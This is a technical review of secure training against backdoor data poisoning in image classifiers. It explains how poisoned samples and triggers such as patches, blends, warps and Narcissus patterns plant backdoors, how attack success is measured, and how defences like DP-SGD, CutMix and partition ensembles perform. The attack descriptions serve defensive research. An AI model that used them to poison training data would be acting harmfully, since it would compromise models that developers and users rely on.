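# Training a clean classifier from scratch on poisoned data: benign accuracy against attack success rate

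## Poisoned training data and the aim of secure training

A backdoor attack trains an image classifier to sort ordinary pictures correctly but to return a class chosen by the attacker, the target class, when a picture carries a certain pattern or distortion, the trigger. An attacker can plant a backdoor through the training data alone, by altering some examples that somebody else then unknowingly trains on. Secure training is the attempt to train a model with no backdoor on such a data set as given. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) ask in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, "Is it possible to train a clean model on poisoned data?"

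### How altered data plants a backdoor

CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, frog and horse. Suppose an attacker puts a small coloured patch on 5,000 of the training images and changes their labels to "airplane". These images are now poisoned samples, and the poisoning rate, their share of the training set, is 10%.

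A neural network passes an image through layers of adjustable numbers and returns a probability for each class. Training adjusts those numbers to lower the loss, a measure of how far the network's predictions are from the labels. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the labelled class. This loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. One pass through the training set is called an epoch, and a training run commonly takes a hundred or more.

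This process does not distinguish true labels from false ones. A picture of a frog with a patch and the label "airplane" has a high loss until the network learns to use some feature of the picture to predict "airplane", and the relabelled frogs, horses and ships have the patch in common. Li and colleagues describe the total loss as the sum of the losses on a clean task (here the 45,000 untouched images) and a backdoor task (the 5,000 altered ones), and ordinary training learns both tasks.

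In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) ran almost exactly this attack, using a two-by-two-pixel patch and a ResNet-18, a common image network of moderate size. Trained on the poisoned data in the ordinary way, with no defense, the network classified 93.80% of ordinary test images correctly (its benign accuracy) and assigned 100% of triggered test images to the target class (its attack success rate). Researchers judge every procedure in this field by these two scores. The same network trained on unpoisoned data reached a benign accuracy of 93.87%. A developer who checks the model on ordinary held-out images would therefore see a difference of only 0.07 percentage points, too small to cause alarm.

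An attacker can succeed with far less poisoned data than the 10% that many experiments use by convention, which is 5,000 images in CIFAR-10. Of six attacks that Li and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10 at different rates, four came close to 100% success at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, or 250 images. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017), an early study of face recognition, reports a success rate above 90% after adding around 50 poisoned samples to some 600,000 clean ones.

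### What the attacker and the defender control

The attacker considered here can modify the training set at will but cannot change the network's structure, the loss or any other part of the training, as Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) specify in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*.

Some early attacks did not keep to this limit. In *BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), the attacker is an outside firm that a customer pays to train a network, so it is free to alter the training procedure. The attacker in Chen and colleagues' work knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data and can only add a few samples, perhaps as an insider on the team that collects them. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes an attacker who needs no insider and publishes a poisoned data set on a public site such as GitHub or Hugging Face, where the victim downloads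 it for training.

Attackers can also insert backdoors without poisoning the training data. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys attacks that edit the weights of a released model or flip single bits in the memory of a deployed one. Secure training does not protect against these attacks and is not meant to.

The defender has full control of the training: the network, the loss, the number of epochs, which samples to use and whether to use their labels. In the setting of Li and colleagues, however, the defender does not know the trigger, the target class, how many samples are poisoned or how they are distributed, and may not know whether any are poisoned. Huang and colleagues add that the defender has no separate set of images known to be clean, which many other defences require. In the CIFAR-10 example, the defender has 50,000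 labelled pictures but does not know that the trigger is a patch, that the target class is "airplane", that 5,000 pictures are poisoned, or even that any are. A list of the poisoned samples would solve the problem, since the defender could leave them out and train on the remaining 45,000.

Some training-time defences relax the last condition and assume a small clean set. Zhao and Wressnegger distinguish these from defences that use no clean reference data, and regard training without such data as the most practical setting and an exceptionally difficult one. It is practical because people who download data from strangers seldom have a verified sample of the same data, and difficult because without one they have nothing trustworthy to compare a suspicious image with.

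### The triggers that recur

Studies of secure training mostly reuse the same small set of attacks. These attacks differ mainly in whether they change the labels of the poisoned examples.

In a dirty-label attack, the attacker relabels samples from other classes as the target class, as in the CIFAR-10 example. The BadNets trigger is a small fixed patch; Gu and colleagues showed that a sticker on a stop sign could make a backdoored classifier classify it as a speed limit sign. The Trojan trigger is also a small patch, but its pixels are optimised against a trained network. The Blend trigger, from Chen and colleagues, is a faint picture laid over the entire image. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) warps the image very slightly rather than adding anything to it. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) describes IAB, which gives each image its own pattern that does not work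 on other images.

Some triggers are much harder for people to notice than others. When Nguyen and Tran asked people to tell altered images from genuine ones, the participants misjudged 38.6% of the warped images, 8.7% of those with a patch and 1.4% of those with a blended overlay.

WaNet and IAB were designed for an attacker who runs the training. To adapt WaNet to an attacker who can change only the data, Zhao and Wressnegger applied the warping once, to the data set, and left the training unchanged. The adapted attack still had a success rate of 99.92% on an undefended ResNet-18. Results "against WaNet" in this literature are usually against an adaptation of this kind.

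Dirty labels can expose an attack, because a frog labelled "airplane" looks wrong to anyone who opens the file. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to rank a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned, by loss. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, which were plainly mislabelled. Those 20 are enough to reveal the attack, but removing them would not make the data safe, because about 80 poisoned images would remain.

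A clean-label attack avoids this by altering only samples that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct. But this makes the trigger harder to teach, because the network can classify a patched airplane correctly from its wings without learning to rely on the patch. When Turner and colleagues put the BadNets patch on target-class images and changed nothing else, the success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the possible target classes, even with 25% poisoning. The size of the target class also limits the poisoning rate. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of airplanes, so a clean-label attacker would have to alter all of them to reach a poisoning rate of 10%.

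Three clean-label attacks come up repeatedly. The label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues, which later papers abbreviate as CL or CLB, distorts target-class images to make their real content harder to recognise, then adds a patch. *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (Barni, Kallas and Tondi, 2019) introduced SIG, which lays faint wave-like stripes over target-class images. SIG needs to alter many of these images. In a version for handwritten digits that used a gentle brightness ramp instead of stripes, the attack weakened rapidly once it altered less than a fifth of the target class. Narcissus uses a pattern that the attacker has optimised to point towards the target class.

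*Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) deserves the most attention of the three because it doesn't need many poisoned images. It altered 0.05% of the training images in Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes, and 85.81% of triggered test images were then classified as the target class. Earlier clean-label attacks achieved 1.72% at the same poisoning rate, which on CIFAR-10 would come to 25 images. The attacker needs to see only examples of the target class and some loosely related public pictures. The attack therefore suits data sets such as those for face recognition, where each user contributes their own photographs and cannot see anybody else's. A later section discusses why such triggers can survive a defence that removes an ordinary patch.

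### What counts as secure training

With no list of poisoned samples, a defender has to change how the network learns. Many procedures do so by treating the network as two parts. The feature extractor, which is every layer before the final classifying layers, turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and the final layers use these to predict the class. Self-supervised learning trains a feature extractor without labels, on a task built from the images themselves, such as giving similar features to two differently cropped copies of one picture. This is useful here because it is the false labels that tie the patch to "airplane", so Huang and colleagues hide all labels during the first stage of their procedure. Semi-supervised learning uses the labels of some samples and only the images of the rest, so a trainer who distrusts a sample can remove its label and still train on the image.

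Many secure training procedures split the training set into samples to treat as benign and samples to treat as suspect. The defender can do this without starting with a detector, because the signal for the sorting comes from the procedure's own training on the poisoned set. Li and colleagues look at which samples reach a low loss early. Chen, Wu and Wang (2022), in *Effective Backdoor Defense by Exploiting Sensitivity of Poisoned Samples*, train a backdoored network for a few epochs on the poisoned set, then measure how much each image's features change when they rotate or otherwise transform the image. Neither method starts with a clean sample, a known trigger or an existing detector. Both can missort samples, and much of the difference between procedures depends on how many poisoned samples the sorting mistakes for benign ones.

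Two related kinds of defence differ from secure training in what they start with or what they produce. Filtering the data beforehand produces a list of suspect samples or a cleaned data set, often with outside help. In *SCR* (2026), for example, the defender knows nothing about the attack but has a small set of clean labelled images. Repair starts with a trained model and tries to remove any backdoor it contains. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), a paper on language models, describes the defender in this setting as the recipient of a model rather than its trainer.

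These categories overlap in practice. Chen, Wu and Wang build both a secure training procedure and a repair procedure on the same sorting step. Several secure training procedures end by discarding the suspect samples and training normally on the rest, which is effectively filtering. They still count as secure training because they need only the suspect dataset and produce a trained model, which is what researchers test. The aim has stayed much the same. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) again offers clean training under attack "without any additional data".

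According to Huang and colleagues, secure training should keep the model from assigning triggered inputs to the target class and preserve high accuracy on benign ones. The second goal applies even when there was no attack, because the defender cannot tell whether the data contains poison and will therefore also run the procedure on clean data. Li and colleagues warn that this may discard many valuable samples unnecessarily. Zhao and Wressnegger tested their own splitting procedure, HARVEY, on unpoisoned CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18 reached 93.79% accuracy, compared with 93.87% under ordinary training, while a much smaller network fell from 89.42% to 88.52%.

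## How benign accuracy and attack success are measured and weighed

Huang and colleagues define benign accuracy (BA) and the attack success rate (ASR) as probabilities over the test set:

BA = Pr[ C(x) = y ]

ASR = Pr[ C(G(x)) = t, given that y ≠ t ]

Here x is a test image, y is its true class, C(x) is the class the trained classifier returns, G(x) is the same image with the trigger added, and t is the target class.

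The condition y ≠ t excludes the target class's own images from the attack success rate. If the target class is "airplane" and the model classifies a patched airplane as "airplane", the answer is correct and doesn't show whether the patch had any effect. Counting such answers would also inflate the score. The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images of each class, so a backdoor-free model that recognises 94% of airplanes would get 940 "successes" from them, giving it an attack success rate of at least 9.4% over all 10,000 images.

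That leaves 9,000 images for measuring the attack success rate. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on filtering poisoned data with a few verified examples, uses exactly this set. One percentage point of benign accuracy is 100 images, and one point of attack success is 90. When Zhao and Wressnegger used HARVEY to train a ResNet-18 on data poisoned with the BadNets patch, the model had a benign accuracy of 93.34% and an attack success rate of 0.56%. It therefore misclassified 666 ordinary images and assigned about 50 triggered ones to the target class. The undefended model misclassified 620 ordinary images and all 9,000 triggered ones.

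The number of test images used to calculate the attack success rate depends on the attack. Some attacks redirect only one source class, and for these Zeng and colleagues calculate the rate on test images from that class alone. On CIFAR-10 that would be 1,000 images, so one percentage point would equal ten images.

### The floor under the attack success rate

Removing a backdoor completely does not bring the attack success rate to zero, because a clean model makes mistakes and some of them land on the target class. Take a model with 94% benign accuracy and suppose the trigger has no effect on it. It misclassifies 6% of the 9,000 triggered images, which is 540. If these errors spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, a ninth of them, or 60 images, come out as "airplane". That is 0.67% of 9,000. With K classes, the floor is

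floor = (1 − BA) / (K − 1)

An attack success rate near 1% on CIFAR-10 can therefore mean complete removal, and the difference between rates of 0.6% and 0.9% is not evidence that one procedure removes more of the backdoor than another. For HARVEY's accuracy of 93.34%, the formula gives an attack success rate of 0.74%, slightly more than the 0.56% that Zhao and Wressnegger measured.

A classifier makes some errors more often than others. It confuses cats with dogs more than with trucks, so the floor is higher when the target class is "dog" than when it is "truck". The trigger can also mislead a model that was not trained on it, because a blended overlay hides part of the picture and the Narcissus pattern is designed to point towards the target class. A tester can account for both effects by running the triggered images through a model trained on unpoisoned data. *Resurrecting Trust in Facial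 Recognition* (2022) describes a similar check. The researchers ran the attacker's ordinary photographs, without a trigger, through face recognition models trained on unpoisoned data. These models mistook the attacker for the target person about as often as one of the poisoned models did, so the researchers attributed those apparent successes to natural misclassification.

Attack success can also fall well below the floor. Chen, Wu and Wang report 0.00% attack success against the Trojan trigger at an accuracy of 93.72%, where the formula gives 0.70%, or about 63 images. Their procedure trains the classifier away from the labels of suspected samples, which probably teaches it to avoid the target class when the trigger is present. Such a model is no cleaner than one at the floor because it still reacts to the trigger, even though the reaction helps the defender.

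Even when an attack fails by the usual measure, the model may still mislabel the triggered image, for example by classifying a patched frog as "ship" when the target is another class. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, therefore adds a third score, robust accuracy, which is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to their true class. Robust accuracy and attack success cannot add up to more than 100%, and the remainder is the share of triggered images assigned to some other wrong class.

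### All-to-all attacks

An all-to-all attack has no single target class. The trigger shifts every class to the next one, so that a triggered airplane (class 0) should come out as an automobile (class 1), and a truck (class 9) as an airplane. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, set the target of an image with true class y to (y + 1) mod K. The score becomes

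ASR = Pr[ C(G(x)) = (y + 1) mod K ]

No image has its own class as its target, so the tester can use all 10,000 images. If errors are spread evenly, the floor is the same as before, but in practice it now depends on how often the model confuses each class with the next one.

The maximum attack success rate varies more between types of attack than the minimum. Under an ordinary attack, a model can reach 100% by reacting to the trigger alone. Under an all-to-all attack, the target is the class after the true one, so the model must also recognise the object, and errors in recognition lower attack success as well as benign accuracy. Zhu and colleagues measured an attack success rate without a defence of 74.42% on CIFAR-10, but only 27.81% on Tiny ImageNet, where the model's benign accuracy was 55.99%. An attack success rate of 20% after a defence would therefore mean that most of the backdoor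 is gone on CIFAR-10, but relatively little of it on Tiny ImageNet.

### Putting the two scores together

A model can easily do well on either score alone. One that never predicts "airplane" has an attack success rate of zero, and its benign accuracy drops only because it misclassifies the 1,000 airplanes. In a less artificial case, Han and colleagues found that a filter called FLARE held the success rates of four attacks to about 10% or less but left models with benign accuracies between 46% and 55%. Researchers who want a ranking therefore often combine the two scores.

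Chen, Wu and Wang subtract one from the other and treat a larger BA − ASR as the mark of a better method. Zhu and colleagues introduced the defence effectiveness rating (DER), which compares the defended model with the undefended one. Writing 0 for the undefended model and 1 for the defended one, it is

DER = [ max(0, ASR₀ − ASR₁) − max(0, BA₀ − BA₁) + 1 ] / 2

The rating is 1 if the defence cuts attack success from 100% to 0% with no loss of accuracy. It is 0 if accuracy falls from 100% to 0% while attack success stays the same. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, which readers could easily mistake for half protection. Zhu and colleagues devised the rating for a repair method, and Wei, Zha and Wu (2024) applied it to secure training in *Mitigating Backdoor Attack by Injecting Proactive Defensive Backdoor*.

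The two combined scores are less independent than they look. When a defence lowers both accuracy and attack success, the "max" terms have no effect and the rating can be rearranged as

DER = [ (BA₁ − ASR₁) − (BA₀ − ASR₀) + 1 ] / 2

The second bracket is the same for every defence tested on the same undefended model, so the rating and the simple difference put those defences in the same order, except that they can disagree when a defence raises accuracy, because the rating ignores gains. Against a label-consistent attack, where the undefended model had only 84.55% accuracy, Zhu and colleagues' own repair method reached 90.72% accuracy and 3.52% attack success. A rival method that prunes the network reached 82.55% and 0.18%. The repair method scores higher than the pruning method on the simple difference (87.20 points against 82.37) but lower on the rating (0.982 against 0.989).

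Ratings for different attacks are not comparable either, because a weak attack leaves a defence little attack success to remove. Even a perfect defence against the all-to-all attack on Tiny ImageNet could score no more than (0.2781 + 1) / 2, or 0.64.

### Two defences with the same combined score

In a hypothetical example using the CIFAR-10 test set, an undefended model has 94% benign accuracy and 100% attack success. Defence A reduces these to 79% and 1%, and defence B reduces them to 93% and 15%.

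| | Benign accuracy | Attack success rate | Ordinary images misclassified | Triggered images in the target class | BA − ASR | DER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94% | 100% | 600 | 9,000 | −6 points | 0.50 |
| Defence A | 79% | 1% | 2,100 | 90 | 78 points | 0.92 |
| Defence B | 93% | 15% | 700 | 1,350 | 78 points | 0.92 |

The rating is (0.99 − 0.15 + 1) / 2 for A and (0.85 − 0.01 + 1) / 2 for B. Both come to 0.92, although the two models are very different. A gets one ordinary picture in five wrong but shows no sign of a backdoor, since errors alone could produce an attack success rate of 2.3% in a model this inaccurate. In B, errors alone could produce a rate of only about 0.8%, so its attack success rate of 15% means that part of the backdoor has survived.

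Which is preferable depends on how often each kind of error happens in use and what it costs. Let p be the share of inputs that carry the trigger, e the cost of an ordinary error, and s the cost of a successful attack. Leaving aside triggered images that land in some third class, the average cost per input is

cost = (1 − p) × (1 − BA) × e + p × ASR × s

Compared with B, defence A adds 0.14 × (1 − p) × e in ordinary errors and saves 0.14 × p × s in attacks. The 0.14 cancels, so A is cheaper when

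s / e > (1 − p) / p

If half of all inputs carry the trigger, A is the better choice if an attack does more harm than an ordinary error. If one input in a thousand carries it, A is better only if an attack does more than 999 times as much harm. Using the combined scores, which are tied, amounts to assuming that triggered and ordinary inputs are equally common and that both kinds of error do equal harm, which is true in few applications.

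For an app that sorts holiday photographs, B is clearly better. The choice is harder for a door that opens when it recognises a face, because the attacker decides when to present the trigger and can try again. If each attempt uses a different picture and succeeds independently of the others, ten attempts have an 80% chance of succeeding at least once against B, compared with 10% against A. A security team might accept misidentifying many ordinary visitors to get that reduction, or might decide that neither model is fit for use.

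### Averages and worst cases

Studies usually test a procedure against several attacks and report the average. But an attacker who knows or guesses the procedure will choose a trigger that survives it, so the average is not the right summary, as it would be if attackers drew their triggers at random from the same list.

An average attack success rate can also be far from the rate for any individual attack. Wei and colleagues tested Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), the procedure of Li and colleagues, against seven attacks on CIFAR-10. The attack success rate was below 0.1% for four of them and between 95% and 100% for the other three. ABL either removed the backdoor or left it intact, but a reader who saw only the average of 42.17% might think it weakened every backdoor by about half.

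The choice of attacks also affects the average. Chen, Wu and Wang report only attacks that succeed more than 85% of the time without a defence. This is sensible because an attack that fails anyway would lower the average even if the defence did nothing, but studies with different rules will get different averages.

Zhao and Wressnegger report the worst case alongside the average, which is more useful to a defender. But the worst accuracy and the worst attack success rate can come from different attacks. In their tests of ABL on a ResNet-18, the worst accuracy was 79.39%, under a label-consistent attack that succeeded only 0.84% of the time. The worst attack success rate was 55.81%, under WaNet, where accuracy was 88.74%. A worst case also covers only the attacks that someone tried, so it is a lower limit on what a determined attacker could achieve.

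### Scoring on unpoisoned data

Suppose one in a hundred downloaded data sets is poisoned, and a developer runs the procedure on all of them. For the other 99, any loss of accuracy brings no protection in return, so nearly all of the expected loss comes from unpoisoned data. That loss should be measured against the accuracy of the same network trained in the ordinary way on the same unpoisoned data.

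Results on poisoned data are a poor guide to this loss. For instance, Chen, Wu and Wang always treat the 5% of samples that react most to image transformations as poisoned. Many of these 2,500 images may carry the trigger if CIFAR-10 has been poisoned, but if it hasn't, all of them are clean and the procedure would train the classifier away from their correct labels.

If the tester then adds the trigger to the test images, the same run gives a measured floor for the attack success rate. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 183 defence papers, recommends reporting accuracy without an attack. In its own runs on unpoisoned CIFAR-100, twelve of thirteen defences had attack success rates between 0.3% and 0.8%.

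### Tuning with knowledge the defender lacks

Every procedure has settings, such as the loss below which a sample counts as suspect or the number of training epochs before splitting the data. A researcher who planted the trigger can try several values and keep the one with the lowest attack success rate. A defender cannot calculate that rate without knowing the trigger and the target class, so cannot choose settings this way.

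Choosing a defense's threshold separately for each attack can have a large effect on published results. If one threshold stops a patch but lets a warped image through, and another does the reverse, a researcher who picks the threshold for each attack will report that the defense stops both. A defender has to pick one threshold and will be open to one of the attacks.

Zhao and Wressnegger acknowledge the problem for one variant of their own method, whose results they could improve by tuning a threshold if they knew which samples were poisoned. They instead use a loss with a fixed range and split the data at the midpoint of that range. Huang and colleagues keep their own procedure at one setting throughout, but report the best result of a search in each case for two rival methods. This favours the rivals, and no defender could count on achieving their figures. In related work on detecting triggered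 inputs to a finished model, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) similarly chooses the operating point with the highest defence effectiveness rating, which nobody can calculate without the attack success rate.

Tuning on held-out accuracy can favor a backdoored model if the held-out images come from the same untrusted source as the training data. Suppose 10% of them are dirty-label poisoned samples. A fully backdoored model with 94% accuracy on ordinary images gives the poisoned ones their false labels and scores 0.9 × 94% + 0.1 × 100%, or 94.6%. A clean model with the same accuracy on ordinary images predicts almost none of the false labels and scores about 84.7%, so a defender who picks the setting with the higher score will choose the backdoored model. Without trusted images, it is safer to fix the settings before seeing any results. A study can imitate this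 by choosing settings on some attacks and testing them on others.

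## Limiting the influence of every training sample

A defender who cannot tell which samples are poisoned can still limit how much any single sample affects the trained model. Because the limit applies to every sample, the defense does not rely on correctly separating poisoned samples from clean ones. But clean samples lose influence too, and how much accuracy falls depends heavily on how the defender imposes the limit.

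### Clipped and noisy gradients

Ordinary training proceeds in small steps, each based on a batch of perhaps 200 images. For each image, the training program computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to the network that would lower the loss on that image fastest. It then averages the gradients and adjusts the network accordingly. An image with a high loss tends to have a large gradient, so a few mislabelled images can change the network more than many images it already classifies correctly.

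Differentially private gradient descent (DP-SGD) shortens every gradient that is longer than a fixed bound and adds random noise to the sum:

θ ← θ − (η / B) × [ Σᵢ gᵢ × min(1, C / ‖gᵢ‖) + z ], with z drawn from N(0, σ²C²)

θ denotes the network's parameters, η the step size, B the number of images in the batch, gᵢ the gradient for image i and ‖gᵢ‖ its length. The defender chooses the bound C and the noise scale σ. With C = 1, a gradient of length 10 shrinks to length 1, while one of length 0.5 doesn't change.

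Clipping gradients and adding noise both favour common patterns. Thousands of pictures of airplanes with wings move the network in similar directions, and these small changes add up over many batches while the noise averages out. A pattern that occurs in only a handful of images contributes a few shortened gradients, which the noise can mask. This applies equally to a trigger and to an unusual breed of dog. Du, Jia and Song (2019), in *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection Via Differential Privacy*, acknowledge that their defence exploits the same effect that makes differentially private models less accurate on under-represented groups.

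Differential privacy is a formal guarantee about single samples. If D and D′ are data sets that differ in one sample, M is the training procedure and S is any set of possible results, then

Pr[ M(D) ∈ S ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[ M(D′) ∈ S ] + δ

Small values of ε and δ mean that one sample hardly changes the result. When c samples differ, however, the multiplicative factor in the privacy bound grows from e^ε to e^(cε). With ε = 1 and 250 poisoned images, the factor is e^250, so the bound rules out practically nothing. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether DP-SGD stops an attack of that size.

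Du and colleagues tested DP-SGD on MNIST, which has 60,000 small training images of handwritten digits. They inverted four pixels in a corner of the poisoned images and raised each label by one, which makes this an all-to-all attack. At a poisoning rate of 5%, DP-SGD reduced attack success from 98.1% to 0.39% and benign accuracy from 99.11% to 97.34%. Clipping without noise did just as well, with 0.3% attack success and 97.46% accuracy. At that accuracy, ordinary classification errors alone would produce an attack success rate of about 0.28%, so clipping removed the backdoor while lowering benign accuracy by less than two points. An epoch could take up to 80 times as long.

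The results are much worse on photographs. Huang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with DP-SGD on poisoned CIFAR-10. The poisoning rate was 5% for the dirty-label attacks and 2.5% for the label-consistent attack, which they ran with both weaker and stronger image distortion. The last column of the table gives the floor calculated from each defended model's accuracy.

| Attack | Undefended: accuracy / attack success | DP-SGD: accuracy / attack success | Attack success from errors alone |
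|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 94.92% / 100% | 44.24% / 14.56% | 6.2% |
| Blend | 94.14% / 98.25% | 53.05% / 20.68% | 5.2% |
| WaNet | 94.29% / 98.64% | 52.13% / 39.78% | 5.3% |
| Label-consistent, weaker | 94.90% / 99.33% | 44.28% / 7.97% | 6.2% |
| Label-consistent, stronger | 94.82% / 99.19% | 69.79% / 9.06% | 3.4% |

Even with the best settings found in a search, DP-SGD lowered accuracy by 41 to 51 points under the dirty-label attacks, and attack success stayed well above the level that classification errors would explain. On a subset of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, accuracy under the Blend attack fell from 82.07% to 55.12%, while the model still assigned 84.17% of triggered images to the target class.

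Two differences from MNIST probably account for this. Photographs of dogs vary far more than handwritten sevens, so a network needs many more uncommon patterns to recognise them, and clipping and noise suppress those patterns. The trigger isn't rare at a poisoning rate of 5%. It appears in 2,500 images, or about ten in every batch of 200, and the fixed patch looks the same each time, while natural features such as an airplane's wing vary between images.

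### Mixing and cutting images

Data augmentation, a common technique, randomly alters each image every time the network trains on it, for instance by cropping or flipping it, so that the network does not memorise exact pixels. Some stronger forms combine two images, which dilutes the contents of each.

Mixup averages two images, x₁ and x₂, and their labels, y₁ and y₂, in the same random proportion λ:

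x = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂ and y = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and splits the label between the two images' classes in proportion to their area. If a rectangle from a picture of a frog covers 30% of a picture of an airplane, the label becomes 70% "airplane" and 30% "frog".

Mixup leaves the whole patch visible but fainter, and its strength still matches the share of "airplane" in the label, so the network can keep using it to predict that class. CutMix breaks this connection between patch and label. If it covers the left half of a patched airplane image with half of a frog image, a patch on the left disappears, but the label is still half "airplane", and the network has to predict that half from the rest of the plane. A patch on the right remains, but now appears with a label that is half "frog".

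Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues tested both methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020). They used a clean-label attack, putting a four-by-four-pixel patch on 10% or all of the training images in one class (1% or 10% of the whole training set) and leaving the labels correct. They measured attack success on patched images from one other class. With the whole class patched, CutMix reduced attack success from 100% to 36% and raised accuracy from 85% to 94%.

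Those figures are averages of only four runs. Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2021), in *DP-InstaHide*, an extended version of the work, averaged 20 runs with different pairs of classes:

| | 10% of the class patched: accuracy / attack success | Whole class patched: accuracy / attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.3% / 45.6% | 85.0% / 98.3% |
| Mixup | 94.4% / 23.9% | 85.3% / 99.8% |
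| CutMix | 95.1% / 7.0% | 94.2% / 14.1% |

The nine-point gain in accuracy comes from repairing damage that the attack caused, so it is weak evidence of how CutMix affects accuracy on ordinary data. When every airplane in the training set has a patch, the network can learn the patch and ignore the airplane. A network that recognised no unpatched airplanes and 94% of everything else would score 84.6%, almost exactly the accuracy measured without CutMix. The comparison with 10% of the class patched is fairer. CutMix still gains 0.8 points there, so the claim of no loss in accuracy holds for this attack.

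Protection is less complete, since an attack success rate of 7% is more than ten times what errors alone would produce in a model with 95.1% accuracy. In the extended work, CutMix was similarly incomplete against two more elaborate clean-label attacks. It reduced the success rate of a label-consistent attack from 65% to 15%, and that of an attack that hides its patch during training from 60% to 10%.

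All of these attacks use a small patch at test time and leave the labels correct, and both conditions favour CutMix. The rectangle that CutMix pastes in can cover a small patch completely, but a blended overlay or a warp spans the entire image, so part of the trigger remains outside the rectangle. Correct labels also make a trigger harder for a model to learn. The experiments therefore do not support extending the claim to Blend, WaNet or dirty-label attacks in general.

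The loss of accuracy also returns when the attacker anticipates the defence. Borgnia and colleagues tested this with Witches' Brew, an attack that subtly alters 1% of the training images so that the model misclassifies one chosen test image. The attack uses no trigger, so the results are only indirect evidence about backdoors. Ordinary training gave 92.08% accuracy and 90% attack success. When the attacker prepared the poison with the defender's augmentation in mind, CutMix kept accuracy at 91.62%, but the attack still succeeded 60% of the time. MaxUp, a harsher method that makes several altered copies of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss, limited the adaptive attack to 20% success but lowered accuracy to 86.05%. DP-SGD with its stronger noise setting did worse than MaxUp on both measures, with 40% attack success and 81.62% accuracy. The 2021 abstract accordingly reports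 "only a small accuracy trade-off".

That later work also connects augmentation to differential privacy. Averaging k images before adding noise reduces each image's weight to 1/k and makes the privacy guarantee at least k times stronger for the same noise. Strong augmentation also helps in self-supervised learning, which uses no labels, by making the feature extractor more likely to ignore triggers.

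### A vote among separately trained models

As tested here, neither DP-SGD nor CutMix provides a useful guarantee against a stated number of poisoned images. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) provides such a guarantee by training many models, each on only a small part of the data.

The procedure assigns every training image to one of k parts, using a fixed rule that depends on that image alone. For example, it can add up the pixel values, divide by k and use the remainder as the number of the part. It trains a separate network on each part, with fixed random settings so that the same part always yields the same network. All k networks vote on each new image, and the class with the most votes wins. Adding or deleting one training image changes one part and therefore at most one vote.

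If the winning class has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the result cannot change as long as the number of added or deleted training images is at most

⌊ (n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2 ⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. Ties go to the class with the lower class number, so t is 1 if the runner-up has the lower class number and 0 otherwise. The gap is halved because a corrupted network can switch its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two votes.

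Suppose 250 networks classify a picture of a frog (class 6), with 150 votes for "frog", 60 for "truck" (class 9) and 40 for other classes. The gap is 90 votes, so adding or deleting up to 45 training images cannot change the answer. If 45 votes switch from "frog" to "truck", both classes have 105, and "frog" wins the tie because it has the lower class number. Altering a training image can move it to a different part, so each altered image counts as one deletion and one addition, and the answer is safe against up to 22 of them.

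A poisoning rate of 1% on CIFAR-10 means 500 altered images. To guarantee that these images cannot change a prediction, the leading class would have to be ahead by at least 2,000 votes, which would take 2,000 networks in complete agreement, each trained on 25 images.

The ensemble might still resist 500 poisoned images in practice. If the images were spread evenly, each part of 200 would contain about two, and a network may not learn a trigger from two examples. The certificate, however, is calculated as if a single changed image were enough to give the attacker control of a network.

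The vote in the example is also unusually decisive. These are the results of Levine and Feizi on CIFAR-10, where the median certificate is the number of additions or deletions at which half of the test images are still guaranteed a correct answer:

| Networks | Images per network | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
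| 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |

With 250 networks, the median certificate of 5 covers two altered images. Even the ensemble of 50 is more than 20 percentage points less accurate than a ResNet-18 trained normally on all the data, although the ensemble's older type of network may explain part of the difference. Results are better on easier tasks such as MNIST, where 1,200 networks reached 95.85% accuracy and a median certificate of 448.

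The guarantee protects against a backdoor only if the trigger does not work on a model trained without poison. It compares the answers that two ensembles, trained with and without the poison, give to the same image, so for a triggered image a certificate shows only that the poison did not change the answer. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) assumes that this condition holds, but a Narcissus pattern may violate it because the pattern already points towards the target class. Certificates for ordinary test images do not cover triggered ones, because a triggered image gets its own vote, which may have a smaller gap.

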